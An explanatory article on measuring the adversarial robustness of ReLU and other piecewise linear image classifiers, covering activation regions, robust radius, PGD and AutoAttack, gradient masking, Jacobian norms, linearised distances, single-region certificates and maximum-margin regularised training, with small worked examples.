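# Jacobian norms and linear-region counts as measures of robustness in piecewise linear neural networks

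## Piecewise linear networks and what robustness means

A neural network classifier takes an input as a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A small, deliberate change to the input can alter the prediction even where a person sees no difference between the two images. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) recounts a decade of work in which attacks reduced networks that were highly accurate on ordinary data to near-zero accuracy. It is therefore useful to know how far an input must move before the prediction changes, but finding that distance takes a lot of computation.

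A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes its input on when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. A network of ReLUs divides the input space into regions and applies one linear function plus a constant in each. Leaky ReLU units (which keep a small slope below zero) and maxout units (which output the largest of several linear functions) have the same effect, and networks built from any of these units are called piecewise linear. In such a network, it takes little computation to measure how steep the function is at an input, or how many regions lie between the input and a perturbed copy. Whether either measurement can estimate the distance to a change of class depends on how the regions fit together.

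### Regions and activation patterns

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the ReLU. For a given input, the unit is on if the sum, including the bias, is positive and off otherwise. The input's activation pattern is the list of which units are on and which are off.

Once the pattern is fixed, nothing non-linear remains, because every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write this out with one diagonal matrix Σ per hidden layer, which has a 1 on the diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For a network with L hidden layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_{L+1}, the logits at any point z with the same pattern are

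f(z) = Vz + a, where V = W_{L+1} Σ_L W_L ⋯ Σ₁ W₁

and a collects the biases. The matrix V is the Jacobian of the logits, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input. Multiplying by Σ wipes out the rows that belong to inactive units, so the logit Jacobian is simply the product of the weight matrices with the inactive units removed. It is the same everywhere in the region, and one forward pass through the network supplies all that its computation needs.

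The region is a polytope, a convex set with flat sides that may stretch to infinity. As long as the pattern holds, the sum inside each hidden unit is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so requiring the unit to stay on (or off) restricts the input to a half-space, the set of points on one side of a flat surface. In a network with N hidden units, the region is the set of inputs that meet all N requirements.

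A small network from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) illustrates this. It has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. The first layer computes x, y and −y. When the first two units of each layer are on and the third is off, the first layer passes on x and y, and the active units of the second layer compute y − x and y. The output layer then computes (y − x) − y = −x, so the Jacobian is the row (−1, 0). This activation pattern holds where x > 0 and y > x, which is a wedge of the plane.

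Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line (in higher dimensions, a hyperplane). Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, describe the boundaries of deeper units as bent hyperplanes, which are flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where they meet the boundary of an earlier unit. *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) gives an example in which two first-layer units compute x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, and a second-layer unit adds their outputs and subtracts 1. Where both first-layer units are on, the second-layer unit switches along the vertical line x₁ = 0.5. Where only one is on, it switches along a slanted line, x₁ − x₂ = 1 or x₁ + x₂ = 1. Its full boundary is therefore a single line with two bends. Seven of the eight combinations of on and off occur across the three units. The eighth cannot,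 because when both first-layer units are off, the second-layer unit computes −1 and is off too.

### When two activation regions make one linear region

An activation region is the set of inputs that share an activation pattern. A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the network computes a single linear-plus-constant function. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, which usually does little harm, but the two kinds of region can differ.

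The network of Stargalla and colleagues has seven activation patterns. Two hold only along half-lines, so five correspond to regions with positive area. The network computes −y on three of these regions, which adjoin one another, so the function has only three linear pieces: 0, −x and −y. The −y piece is not convex, whereas Hanin and Rolnick prove that activation regions always are.

Hanin and Rolnick describe two ways such mergers can happen. A whole layer may switch off, so that changes in the other units no longer reach the output, or the functions on two neighbouring regions may coincide. A network never has more linear regions than activation regions, and for typical weights the two numbers are close. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explicitly assumes that they are equal and notes that this fails when a layer switches off. The choice of definition affects region counts.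 Stargalla and colleagues find six non-equivalent definitions in the literature, which give counts of 3, 4, 5 and 7 on their small network. The choice does not affect the Jacobian, which is the same on both sides of a boundary where the linear function does not change.

### A network with one input

Most of the difficulties with cheap robustness measures already appear in a network with a single input and two hidden units:

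g(x) = 2 − 0.1·max(0, x + 10) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

The network predicts one class when g is positive and the other when g is negative. Here g stands for the difference between two logits, so its absolute value is the margin, the predicted class's score minus the highest other score. The two units switch on at x = −10 and x = 0.5, which gives three linear regions.

| Inputs | Units on | g(x) | Slope |
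|---|---|---|---|
| x below −10 | none | 2 | 0 |
| x from −10 to 0.5 | the unit with x + 10 | 1 − 0.1x | −0.1 |
| x above 0.5 | both | 2 − 2.1x | −2.1 |

The fourth conceivable pattern never occurs, since any x above 0.5 is also above −10. Here each activation region is also a linear region.

The test input is x = 0, where g = 1, so the margin is 1. To the left, g rises slowly to 2 and stays there, so the class never changes. To the right, g falls with slope −0.1 until x = 0.5, where it equals 0.95. Beyond that point the slope is −2.1, and g reaches zero at x = 2/2.1, or about 0.952. The margin therefore shrinks by only 5% over more than half the distance to the class boundary, and the other 95% disappears over the remaining 0.452.

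### Robust radius and robust accuracy

That distance of 0.952 is the robust radius of the network at x = 0: the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call the same quantity pointwise robustness, and Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call it the minimum adversarial distortion. In symbols, for a perturbation δ and a norm p,

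robust radius at x = the minimum of ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ for which x + δ and x fall in different classes,

often with the further condition that x + δ be a valid input, for instance an image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

With more than one input, the radius depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value among the entries. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines both. If an attacker changes each of the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit by 0.1, the perturbation has l-infinity size 0.1 and l2 size 2.8. A change of 2.8 in a single pixel would have the same l2 size but 28 times the l-infinity size, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm. The two norms are equal when there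 is only one input, so the one-input example doesn't need to specify which is used.

Because a radius describes only one input, researchers usually describe a whole network by fixing a perturbation size ε and reporting robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. These are the correctly classified inputs whose radius exceeds ε. Robust accuracy treats an input that fails at a hundredth of ε the same as one that fails just below ε, so Bastani and colleagues propose also reporting the average radius among the inputs that fail. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that "robust accuracy" commonly means accuracy under one particular attack with a fixed step size. That accuracy is at least as high as the share of inputs that withstand every perturbation.

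### Upper bounds, lower bounds and the value itself

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the class. If it finds one, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the robust radius, though a smaller one may exist that the search missed. A failed attack gives no bound. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to some size changes the class, so that size is a lower bound. Failure to find a certificate is also inconclusive, because the proof method may be too coarse for an input that is robust. An exact verifier computes the radius itself.

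All three are easy to carry out on the one-input network. An attacker who tries x = 1 finds g = −0.1, so the radius is at most 1. For a certificate, g never rises as x grows and g(0.9) = 0.11, so g is positive between −0.9 and 0.9 and the radius is at least 0.9. An exact verifier checks each activation pattern. With both units off, g is always 2. With one unit on, g = 1 − 0.1x, which would reach zero at x = 10, but this formula holds only up to x = 0.5. With both on, g reaches zero at x = 0.952, inside the region where the formula applies, so the radius is 0.952.

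Tjeng and colleagues automate this case analysis as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Each ReLU needs one such variable unless it provably stays on or stays off within the allowed perturbation. This exemption makes the method practical. In one convolutional network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, only about 121 could switch on average under l-infinity perturbations of size 0.1. For that network, an attack gave an upper bound of 95.89% on robust accuracy, the best earlier certificate gave a lower bound of 94.18%, and the exact value was 95.62%. The bounds were further apart for a network with the same architecture trained and tested at size 0.4, where the attack gave 60.78%, the certificate 37.51% and the mixed-integer program 51.02%. Certificates are looser still on networks that were not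 trained with certification in mind. On the small networks that Tjeng and colleagues compared, the best certified l-infinity radius was less than half of the true one.

Exact verification is difficult because there are so many cases to check. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case, and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) cites an early verifier that could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Exact verification is still useful on small networks. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used a verifier to show that a defence had made small MNIST networks harder to fool by any attack, including ones not yet invented.

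Verifiers have improved a lot since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on thirteen tools, led by α,β-CROWN, which quickly computes linear bounds on a network's outputs and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. The benchmarks include residual networks for colour images, with a limit of 100 seconds per question, and an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some questions about the latter let only one pixel change. A typical question is whether a given image is robust at a given ε, so finding the radius takes a series of questions with ε narrowed each time. A tool that runs out of time gives no answer. Many verifiers assume real-number arithmetic, but computers run networks in finite precision, so even an "exact" verifier can disagree with the running network about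 an input very close to the class boundary.

### PGD, AutoAttack and gradient masking

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD starts at the input or at a random point nearby and repeats the step x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L(x))). Here L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse, α is the step size, and Π moves any point outside the allowed ball to the nearest point inside it. The sign is specific to the l-infinity version. On the one-input network, with ε = 1 and α = 0.3, PGD moves from 0 to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, then overshoots to 1.2, and Π moves it back to 1, which is an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset and found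 that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that gradient methods will rarely do much better, but granted that isolated points with higher loss could still exist. The result also depends on the step size, and a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on easy problems.

That dependence on settings led Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, to build AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other maximises a ratio of logit differences that rescaling the logits does not change. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, instead of any such perturbation within ε. Square Attack searches at random, using only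 the network's scores and no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a tighter one than most published defences had reported.

The set should include an attack that doesn't use gradients because of gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, trace masking to several causes, including randomness in the model and numerical instability. The loss may be so jagged that an attack gets stuck, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found for one defence, or it may be flat. Multiplying all logits by a large constant can easily flatten it. This changes no prediction, but it pushes the predicted probability so close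 to 1 that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. On one model that Croce and Hein tested, robust accuracy was 79.67% under the cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. Masking can also be unintentional. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports vanished gradients in over-confident classifiers trained on voting data. According to Athalye and colleagues, one warning sign is that an attack without access to gradients beats one with access. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applied that check to a range of classifiers, and it flagged one type, a classifier with a Laplace kernel.

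The one-input network also has a flat stretch. At x = −12 the slope is exactly zero, so PGD started there never moves, however large ε is, even though the class changes at 0.952. A random restart avoids this problem if it lands to the right of −10. Restarts don't change the slope measured at x = −12, which is zero even though the input's robust radius is about 12.95.

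## The Jacobian norm and what it assumes

The steepness of a network with one input and one score is a single slope. For an image classifier, it is the logit Jacobian J, with a row for each class and a column for each input coordinate. Moving the input by δ within a linear region changes the logits by exactly Jδ. A Jacobian norm reduces this matrix to one number, and the choice of norm determines which perturbations that number describes.

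### Average-case and worst-case sensitivity

The Frobenius norm, written ‖J‖_F, is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of J. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, relate it to random noise. Suppose every input receives independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance s². The i-th logit then changes by the sum of J_ij δ_j over all inputs j. Squaring that sum produces terms in δ_j² and cross terms in δ_j δ_k. The cross terms average to zero because the noise on different inputs is independent, and each δ_j² averages s². Adding up the logits gives

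E‖Jδ‖₂² = s²‖J‖_F²

The squared Frobenius norm is therefore the expected squared change in the output per unit of noise variance. The equation is exact for a linear function, and it holds approximately for a piecewise linear network if the noise is small enough that it rarely moves the input out of its linear region.

The operator norm, ‖J‖₂, is the largest value of ‖Jδ‖₂ over all perturbations δ of l2 length 1, so it measures the effect of a perturbation in the worst direction instead of the average over all directions. If J is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 3 and 4, the operator norm is 4, which a change to the second input alone achieves, and the Frobenius norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. The operator norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, and the Frobenius norm is at most √K times the operator norm for a network with K classes.

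Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, report the Frobenius and operator norms for a convolutional network that sorts small colour images from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes. The squared Frobenius norm was about 32 times the squared operator norm, so the Frobenius norm was about 5.7 times as large. The two norms would be equal if the network were sensitive in only one direction, so a ratio this large means that many directions contributed to its sensitivity.

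The input and output changes need not use the same norm. Tsyganov and colleagues concentrate on the largest l2 length of any column of J, which is the largest change in the logits that a one-unit change to a single pixel value can cause. None of these norms requires computing the full matrix. Automatic differentiation multiplies J or its transpose by a vector in about the time of one backward pass through the network, and a few such products with random vectors estimate the Frobenius norm. Repeated multiplication, known as power iteration, estimates the operator norm. Such shortcuts need checking, because one earlier power method for the largest row length returns 1 instead of 2 with a probability of at least 0.295 on the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1.

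### Random noise in many dimensions

A network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still have adversarial examples very close by. If the margin is linear in d inputs, with gradient w, a perturbation of length r pointing directly against w lowers the margin by r‖w‖₂. The squared entries of a random unit vector average 1/d, so a random perturbation of the same length typically changes the margin by only r‖w‖₂/√d. Random noise must therefore be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case perturbation to change the class. That factor is 28 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, 55 for a CIFAR image with 3,072 pixel values and 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

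*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference by how the contributions of individual input coordinates combine. If every entry of w has size a and an attacker changes each of 784 pixels by 0.1, choosing the most harmful sign for each, the contributions add up to 78.4a. With random signs, the contributions mostly cancel, leaving about 2.8a.

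The damage an attacker can do also grows with image size. Networks usually start training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs per unit, so a unit that reads all d pixels has weights of typical size 1/√d. Shifting each pixel up or down by a fixed small amount changes the unit's output by about the same amount at any image size if the signs are random, but by an amount that grows like √d if they match the signs of the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for the l1 norm of the gradient in many standard deep architectures at initialisation. They also observed it after training, although strong regularisation weakened it.

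*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and others, 2015) relates robustness to random and worst-case perturbations for linear classifiers. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. If the input has d dimensions, the required perturbation is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted one, so an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long. On four image classifiers, with subspaces down to a hundredth of the input dimension, the average measured ratio was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted one. The experiment did not include single random directions, for which the theory needs a much flatter decision boundary. The theory also assumes a smooth boundary, whereas that of a piecewise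 linear network has corners.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the performance lost by making a model robust to random perturbations vanishes as the dimension grows, but the loss from making it robust to adversarial perturbations does not.

The ratio of the two Jacobian norms is at most 10 for a network with 100 classes, however large the images. The factor √d appears instead when the Frobenius norm is used to predict the effect of random noise of a given total length. Random noise of length r changes the CIFAR-100 network's logits by about r‖J‖_F/55, roughly a tenth of the change that noise of the same length causes in the worst direction. Testing a network with random noise therefore causes a large error in estimating its worst-case sensitivity, larger than the fairly mild error from measuring the Frobenius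 norm instead of the operator norm.

### The linearised distance

A norm of J is a rate of change. To turn it into a distance, one also needs to know how much the logits must change before the class does, which is the margin. For a linear margin m with gradient w, Hölder's inequality states that

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with exponent q is the dual of the norm with exponent p. The l2 norm is its own dual, and the l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other. A perturbation δ brings the margin to zero when w·δ = −m, so its p-norm must be at least m/‖w‖_q. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that some direction always attains this bound, and that under the l-infinity norm this direction moves every pixel by the same amount, with the sign given by the gradient. The distance to a linear boundary is therefore exactly m/‖w‖_q.

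Applying this formula to each rival class j of the predicted class c gives the linearised distance:

min over j ≠ c of (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖∇f_c(x) − ∇f_j(x)‖_q

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives the l2 version for a pair of classes by replacing the decision boundary with a flat surface tangent to it. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove that this version equals the robust radius if all the logits stay linear in a ball around x that reaches the decision boundary. Linearity only along the path to the predicted boundary point would not be enough, because the boundary could be closer in another direction. The formula also does not account for limits on valid inputs, so if the nearest boundary point has pixel values below 0 or above 1, the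 radius among valid images can be larger.

The minimum is taken over all other classes because the runner-up does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose the runner-up's logit is 1 below the top one and the difference in gradients has norm 0.5, which gives a distance of 2. Another class may have a logit 2 below the top one but a gradient difference of norm 4, so its boundary is only 0.5 away. With n classes, this takes n gradients per image, which is still little computation compared with verification.

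Using the wrong norm can cause large errors. For a gradient with 784 entries of equal size, the l1 norm is 28 times the l2 norm, so dividing the margin by the l2 norm overstates an l-infinity radius 28-fold.

The gradient must also be that of a difference between logits. For example, a network with a single input x and logits 50x + 1 and 51x has a Jacobian of norm √(50² + 51²), or about 71. The difference between the logits is 1 − x, so the predicted class changes at x = 1 and the robust radius at x = 0 is 1. Dividing the margin at x = 0, which is also 1, by the norm of the whole Jacobian gives 0.014. The operator norm does give a lower bound on the l2 linearised distance. The l2 norm of the difference between two rows of J is at most √2‖J‖₂, so the distance is at least the margin divided by √2‖J‖₂. In this example that bound is 0.0099, about a hundredth of the true value.

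The gradient of the training loss is not a good substitute either. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2021) recommends linearising the logits instead, because they are piecewise linear and the loss is not. The two linearisations give very different results even for a fully linear network with two classes. When the logit gap is 1, the cross-entropy loss is 0.313 and rises at a rate of 0.269 as the gap shrinks. The loss at the class boundary is 0.693, so linear extrapolation of the loss predicts that the gap must shrink by 1.41 instead of 1 to reach the boundary. When the gap is 10, it predicts about 15,000 instead of 10.

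The remaining assumption is that the network is a single linear piece out to the decision boundary, which Etmann and colleagues say is typically violated in practice. They still found a high correlation between the linearised distance and the distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the closest adversarial example, on 1,000 validation images each for an MNIST and an ImageNet model. However, they had trained these models with a penalty on the loss gradient, which may have made them closer to linear than usual. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because estimates that were all ten times too large would correlate perfectly with the true distances.

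### Two networks where the estimate fails

The one-input network g(x) = 2 − 0.1·max(0, x + 10) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) has a margin of 1 and a slope of −0.1 at x = 0. The linearised distance is 1/0.1 = 10, more than ten times the robust radius of 0.952. The estimate extends the slope at x = 0 all the way to x = 10, but the second unit switches on at x = 0.5 and makes the function 21 times as steep. At x = 0.6, the margin is 0.74 and the slope is −2.1, so the linearised distance is 0.352, which is exactly the remaining distance to the boundary.

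The estimate can also be too small. Consider

h(x) = 1 − 2x + 2·max(0, x − 0.3)

where a direct connection from the input to the output supplies the term −2x. At x = 0 the margin is 1 and the slope is −2, so the linearised distance is 0.5. At x = 0.3 the unit switches on and cancels the slope, and h stays at 0.4 for every larger x. To the left of 0, h only rises. The class never changes and the robust radius is infinite.

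The linearised distance is thus neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robust radius. It also ranks these two networks in the wrong order. Both have a margin of 1 at x = 0, and by this estimate g is 20 times as robust as h, but g changes class within a distance of 1 and h never does. Comparing only the slopes, 0.1 for g and 2 for h, gives the same wrong ranking.

### Multiplying the logits by a constant

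A Jacobian norm used without the margin has another defect, even when the network is linear everywhere. Multiplying all the logits by 10 preserves their order at every input, so the predictions and decision boundaries stay the same. But it also multiplies every entry of the logit Jacobian by 10. Ranking models by logit Jacobian norm would therefore place the rescaled network far below the original, although their robust radii are identical.

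Such rescaling happens in practice. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random positive factor at each query to mislead attackers who can see only the scores. Accuracy stays the same, but the model's logit Jacobian norm would change with each query. Bounds that contain only the norm have the same weakness. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) bounds the squared change in a network's output under a perturbation of size ε by ε²‖J‖₂² plus smaller terms. Multiplying the logits by 10 makes the main term 100 times as large but does not affect how easily an attacker can change the class.

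Using softmax probabilities instead of logits replaces this problem with a less predictable one. With two classes and a logit gap m, the predicted class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the slope of p is p(1 − p) times the slope of m. The table shows the effect of the rescaling at x = 0 when the gap is 1 − 2x.

| Quantity at x = 0 | Original | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 1 | 10 |
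| Slope of the gap (absolute value) | 2 | 20 |
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.731 | 0.99995 |
| Slope of that probability (absolute value) | 0.393 | 0.00091 |
| Linearised distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Robust radius | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rescaling does not change the network's robustness, but it shrinks the probability Jacobian by a factor of about 430, which makes the network look much more robust, and increases the logit Jacobian tenfold, which makes the network look much less robust. The effect on the probability Jacobian also depends on the input. Where the original gap is 0.1 instead of 1, the same rescaling makes the probability Jacobian about 7.9 times larger.

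The shrinking is called saturation. Luo and colleagues prove that softmax changes its output by at most half the change in its input, measured in l2 norm, so the operator norm of the probability Jacobian is at most half that of the logit Jacobian. There is no similar lower bound, so the probability Jacobian can be close to zero even when the logit Jacobian is large.

Novak and colleagues use the probability Jacobian because it predicted test performance better than the logit Jacobian in their experiments. They also show that, if the logit gradients are of similar size everywhere, the norm of the Jacobian row for the correct class is roughly proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability given to that class. This is close to zero when the network is confidently right or confidently wrong, so a small norm may reflect only confidence. Some misclassified test points had norms many orders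 of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified points.

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) explains that saturation also causes the gradient masking that occurs with large logits. Rescaling the logits can undo it. Croce and Hein made PGD much stronger by dividing the logits by a constant on the model that looked far more robust under cross-entropy PGD than under the full AutoAttack.

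### Normalisations that remove the scale

Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient solves the scaling problem, because a common factor multiplies both and cancels. Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither. The same cancellation occurs in the FAB attack, which is part of AutoAttack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that the attack's output is the same after any positive rescaling or shift of the logits, since it uses gradients of logit differences. However, dividing by the gradient norm does not account for changes of slope. For 10·g, the linearised distance at x = 0 is still 10, and the robust radius is still 0.952.

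The division has to be done separately for each input. Dividing a model's average gradient norm by its average margin also cancels a common factor, but it can hide inputs with a small linearised distance. For example, two models might both have margins of 1 and 9 on the same two inputs. If the first model's gradient norms are also 1 and 9, both its linearised distances are 1. If the second model's gradient norms are 9 and 1, its distances are 0.11 and 9. The average margin and average gradient norm are 5 for both models, so the ratio of averages cannot distinguish them.

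Other scale-free quantities do not measure distance in the input space. The logit ratio that Croce and Hein use as a loss in AutoAttack divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The ratio contains no gradient, so if a network is stretched until every input must move ten times as far to produce the same logits, the robust radius grows tenfold but the ratio for those logits stays the same.

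It takes less computation to measure the distance to the decision boundary in the last hidden layer, where the remaining function is linear. This distance is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the difference between two classes' output weights. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses the logit margin alone, which is proportional to the distance if the output weights of all pairs of classes are equally far apart. It does so to find the least robust inputs of one model, which works if the order of distances in the hidden layer matches the order in the input space. Comparing different models by their hidden-layer distances is unsafe, because the distances depend on how the weights are scaled. For example, multiplying the last hidden layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 makes the distance ten times as large but leaves every logit unchanged,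 since multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

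## The distance to the edge of a linear region

The linearised distance is far too large for the one-input network g at x = 0 because it does not account for the unit that switches on at x = 0.5. Finding that switch takes little extra computation, because each hidden unit's sum is linear within an activation region and a simple formula gives how far the input must move before the unit switches. If the decision boundary is closer than every switch, the linearised distance is exact.

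### A certificate from a single region

Let z_j(x) be the sum inside hidden unit j at input x, including the bias, and let ∇z_j(x) be its gradient with respect to the input. As long as the other units keep their states, unit j switches on the hyperplane where this sum is zero. Hölder's inequality gives the distance to that hyperplane, just as it gives the linearised distance. Croce and colleagues take the smallest of these distances over all hidden units:

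d_B(x) = min over j of |z_j(x)| / ‖∇z_j(x)‖_q

As before, q is the exponent of the dual norm. The minimum is the distance from x to the nearest face, or flat side, of its region. This holds even though a deeper unit's hyperplane matches the unit's real boundary only inside the region. The point closest to x on the nearest hyperplane is at least as close to x as any other hyperplane is, so it satisfies the other units' constraints and lies on the region's edge.

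Write d_D(x) for the linearised distance, which is the distance to the nearest decision hyperplane of the local linear function. Croce and colleagues prove two statements:

- If d_B ≤ d_D, no perturbation smaller than d_B changes the class.
- If d_D ≤ d_B, the robust radius is exactly d_D.

The ball of radius d_B around x lies inside the linear region, so the network equals its local linear function there. That function predicts the same class at every distance from x below d_D. The network's predicted class is therefore constant up to the smaller of the two distances, so that distance is a certified radius. If d_D is the smaller, the nearest point on the decision hyperplane also lies in the ball, where the hyperplane is a decision boundary of the network itself, so the certified radius cannot exceed d_D.

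For g at x = 0, the units switch at distances of 10 and 0.5, so d_B = 0.5. Since d_D = 10, the certified radius is 0.5, a little over half of the true distance of 0.952. At x = 0.6, the linearised distance of 0.352 is correct, but the nearest face is 0.1 away, so the certified radius is 0.1. At x = 0.8, the nearest face is 0.3 away and the decision boundary is 0.152 away, so the certified radius is exactly the true distance, 0.152.

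Unlike the linearised distance, this certificate never exceeds the true distance to the decision boundary, but it can still rank networks wrongly. The network h(x) = 1 − 2x + 2·max(0, x − 0.3) never changes class, but its ReLU switches on at x = 0.3, so its certificate at x = 0 is 0.3, lower than the 0.5 for g.

The certificate can also be very small for a reason unrelated to robustness, because d_B counts every unit equally, however little the unit affects the output. Suppose we add to g a third unit that contributes −0.0001·max(0, x − 0.01). The robust radius at x = 0 is still 0.952 to three decimal places, but the certificate falls from 0.5 to 0.01. It would fall just as far if the new unit's output weight were zero, which would leave the function unchanged. The scale of a unit's weights does not affect d_B, though, because it cancels, as the scale of the logits does in the linearised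 distance.

### How far one region reaches in ordinary networks

Because d_B is a minimum over all hidden units, it is usually tiny when a network has many. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured it for a four-layer fully connected network with 98% accuracy on MNIST. The median l2 distance from a test image to the nearest face was 0.0006, and the largest among 10,000 images was 0.0091. No two test images shared a linear region. Croce and colleagues test MNIST networks with l2 perturbations of size 0.3. If the two groups scale pixels in the same way, the median distance is about 0.2% of that perturbation size and the largest is about 3%.

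The exact case is therefore rare. It applied to between 0.02% and 1.12% of test images in the ordinary fully connected networks that Croce and colleagues trained, depending on the dataset and depth, and to none in their ordinary convolutional networks.

### Training for larger regions and margins

Croce and colleagues respond by training networks to keep both boundaries away from the training images. Their maximum margin regulariser, or MMR, adds this penalty to the usual loss for each image:

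max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

The first term is positive when a face of the region is closer than γ_B, and the second when the decision boundary is closer than γ_D. d_D is negative for a misclassified image, so the second term penalizes every error. Moving only the closest face would slow training, so the first term averages over many faces, starting with the closest 10% of hidden units and narrowing to 2%. The best values of γ_B and γ_D were equal, and usually 1.5 to 2 times the ε used for testing.

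The table gives results for convolutional networks under l-infinity perturbations. Adversarial training here means training on a mix of clean and PGD-perturbed images. Each cell lists, in percent, the error on clean images, the error under attack, and the certified error. The certified error is the share of images whose correct classification could not be proven, so the true worst-case error lies between the second and third numbers.

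| Dataset and ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | MMR with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.91 / 74.0 / 100 | 0.82 / 3.0 / 100 | 1.19 / 3.6 / 3.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.1 | 9.50 / 96.0 / 100 | 11.54 / 21.5 / 73.0 | 14.50 / 26.6 / 30.7 |
| German traffic signs, 4/255 | 7.11 / 63.0 / 99.5 | 6.84 / 29.5 / 81.0 | 14.88 / 38.3 / 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 24.63 / 91.0 / 100 | 27.04 / 52.5 / 88.5 | 35.38 / 47.9 / 54.2 |

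Adding MMR to adversarial training helped mainly by making robustness easier to prove. It greatly reduced the certified error on all four datasets, but it lowered the error under attack only on CIFAR-10 and raised the clean error on all four.

Croce and colleagues obtained the proofs behind these numbers with two methods stronger than the single-region certificate: the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, and a certificate by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that replaces each ReLU with looser linear constraints. Both work better when few units can switch near the image, which the first MMR term encourages. On 1,000 MNIST images, the mixed-integer program took almost 2,000 minutes on an ordinary network and certified 1% of them. On MMR networks, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

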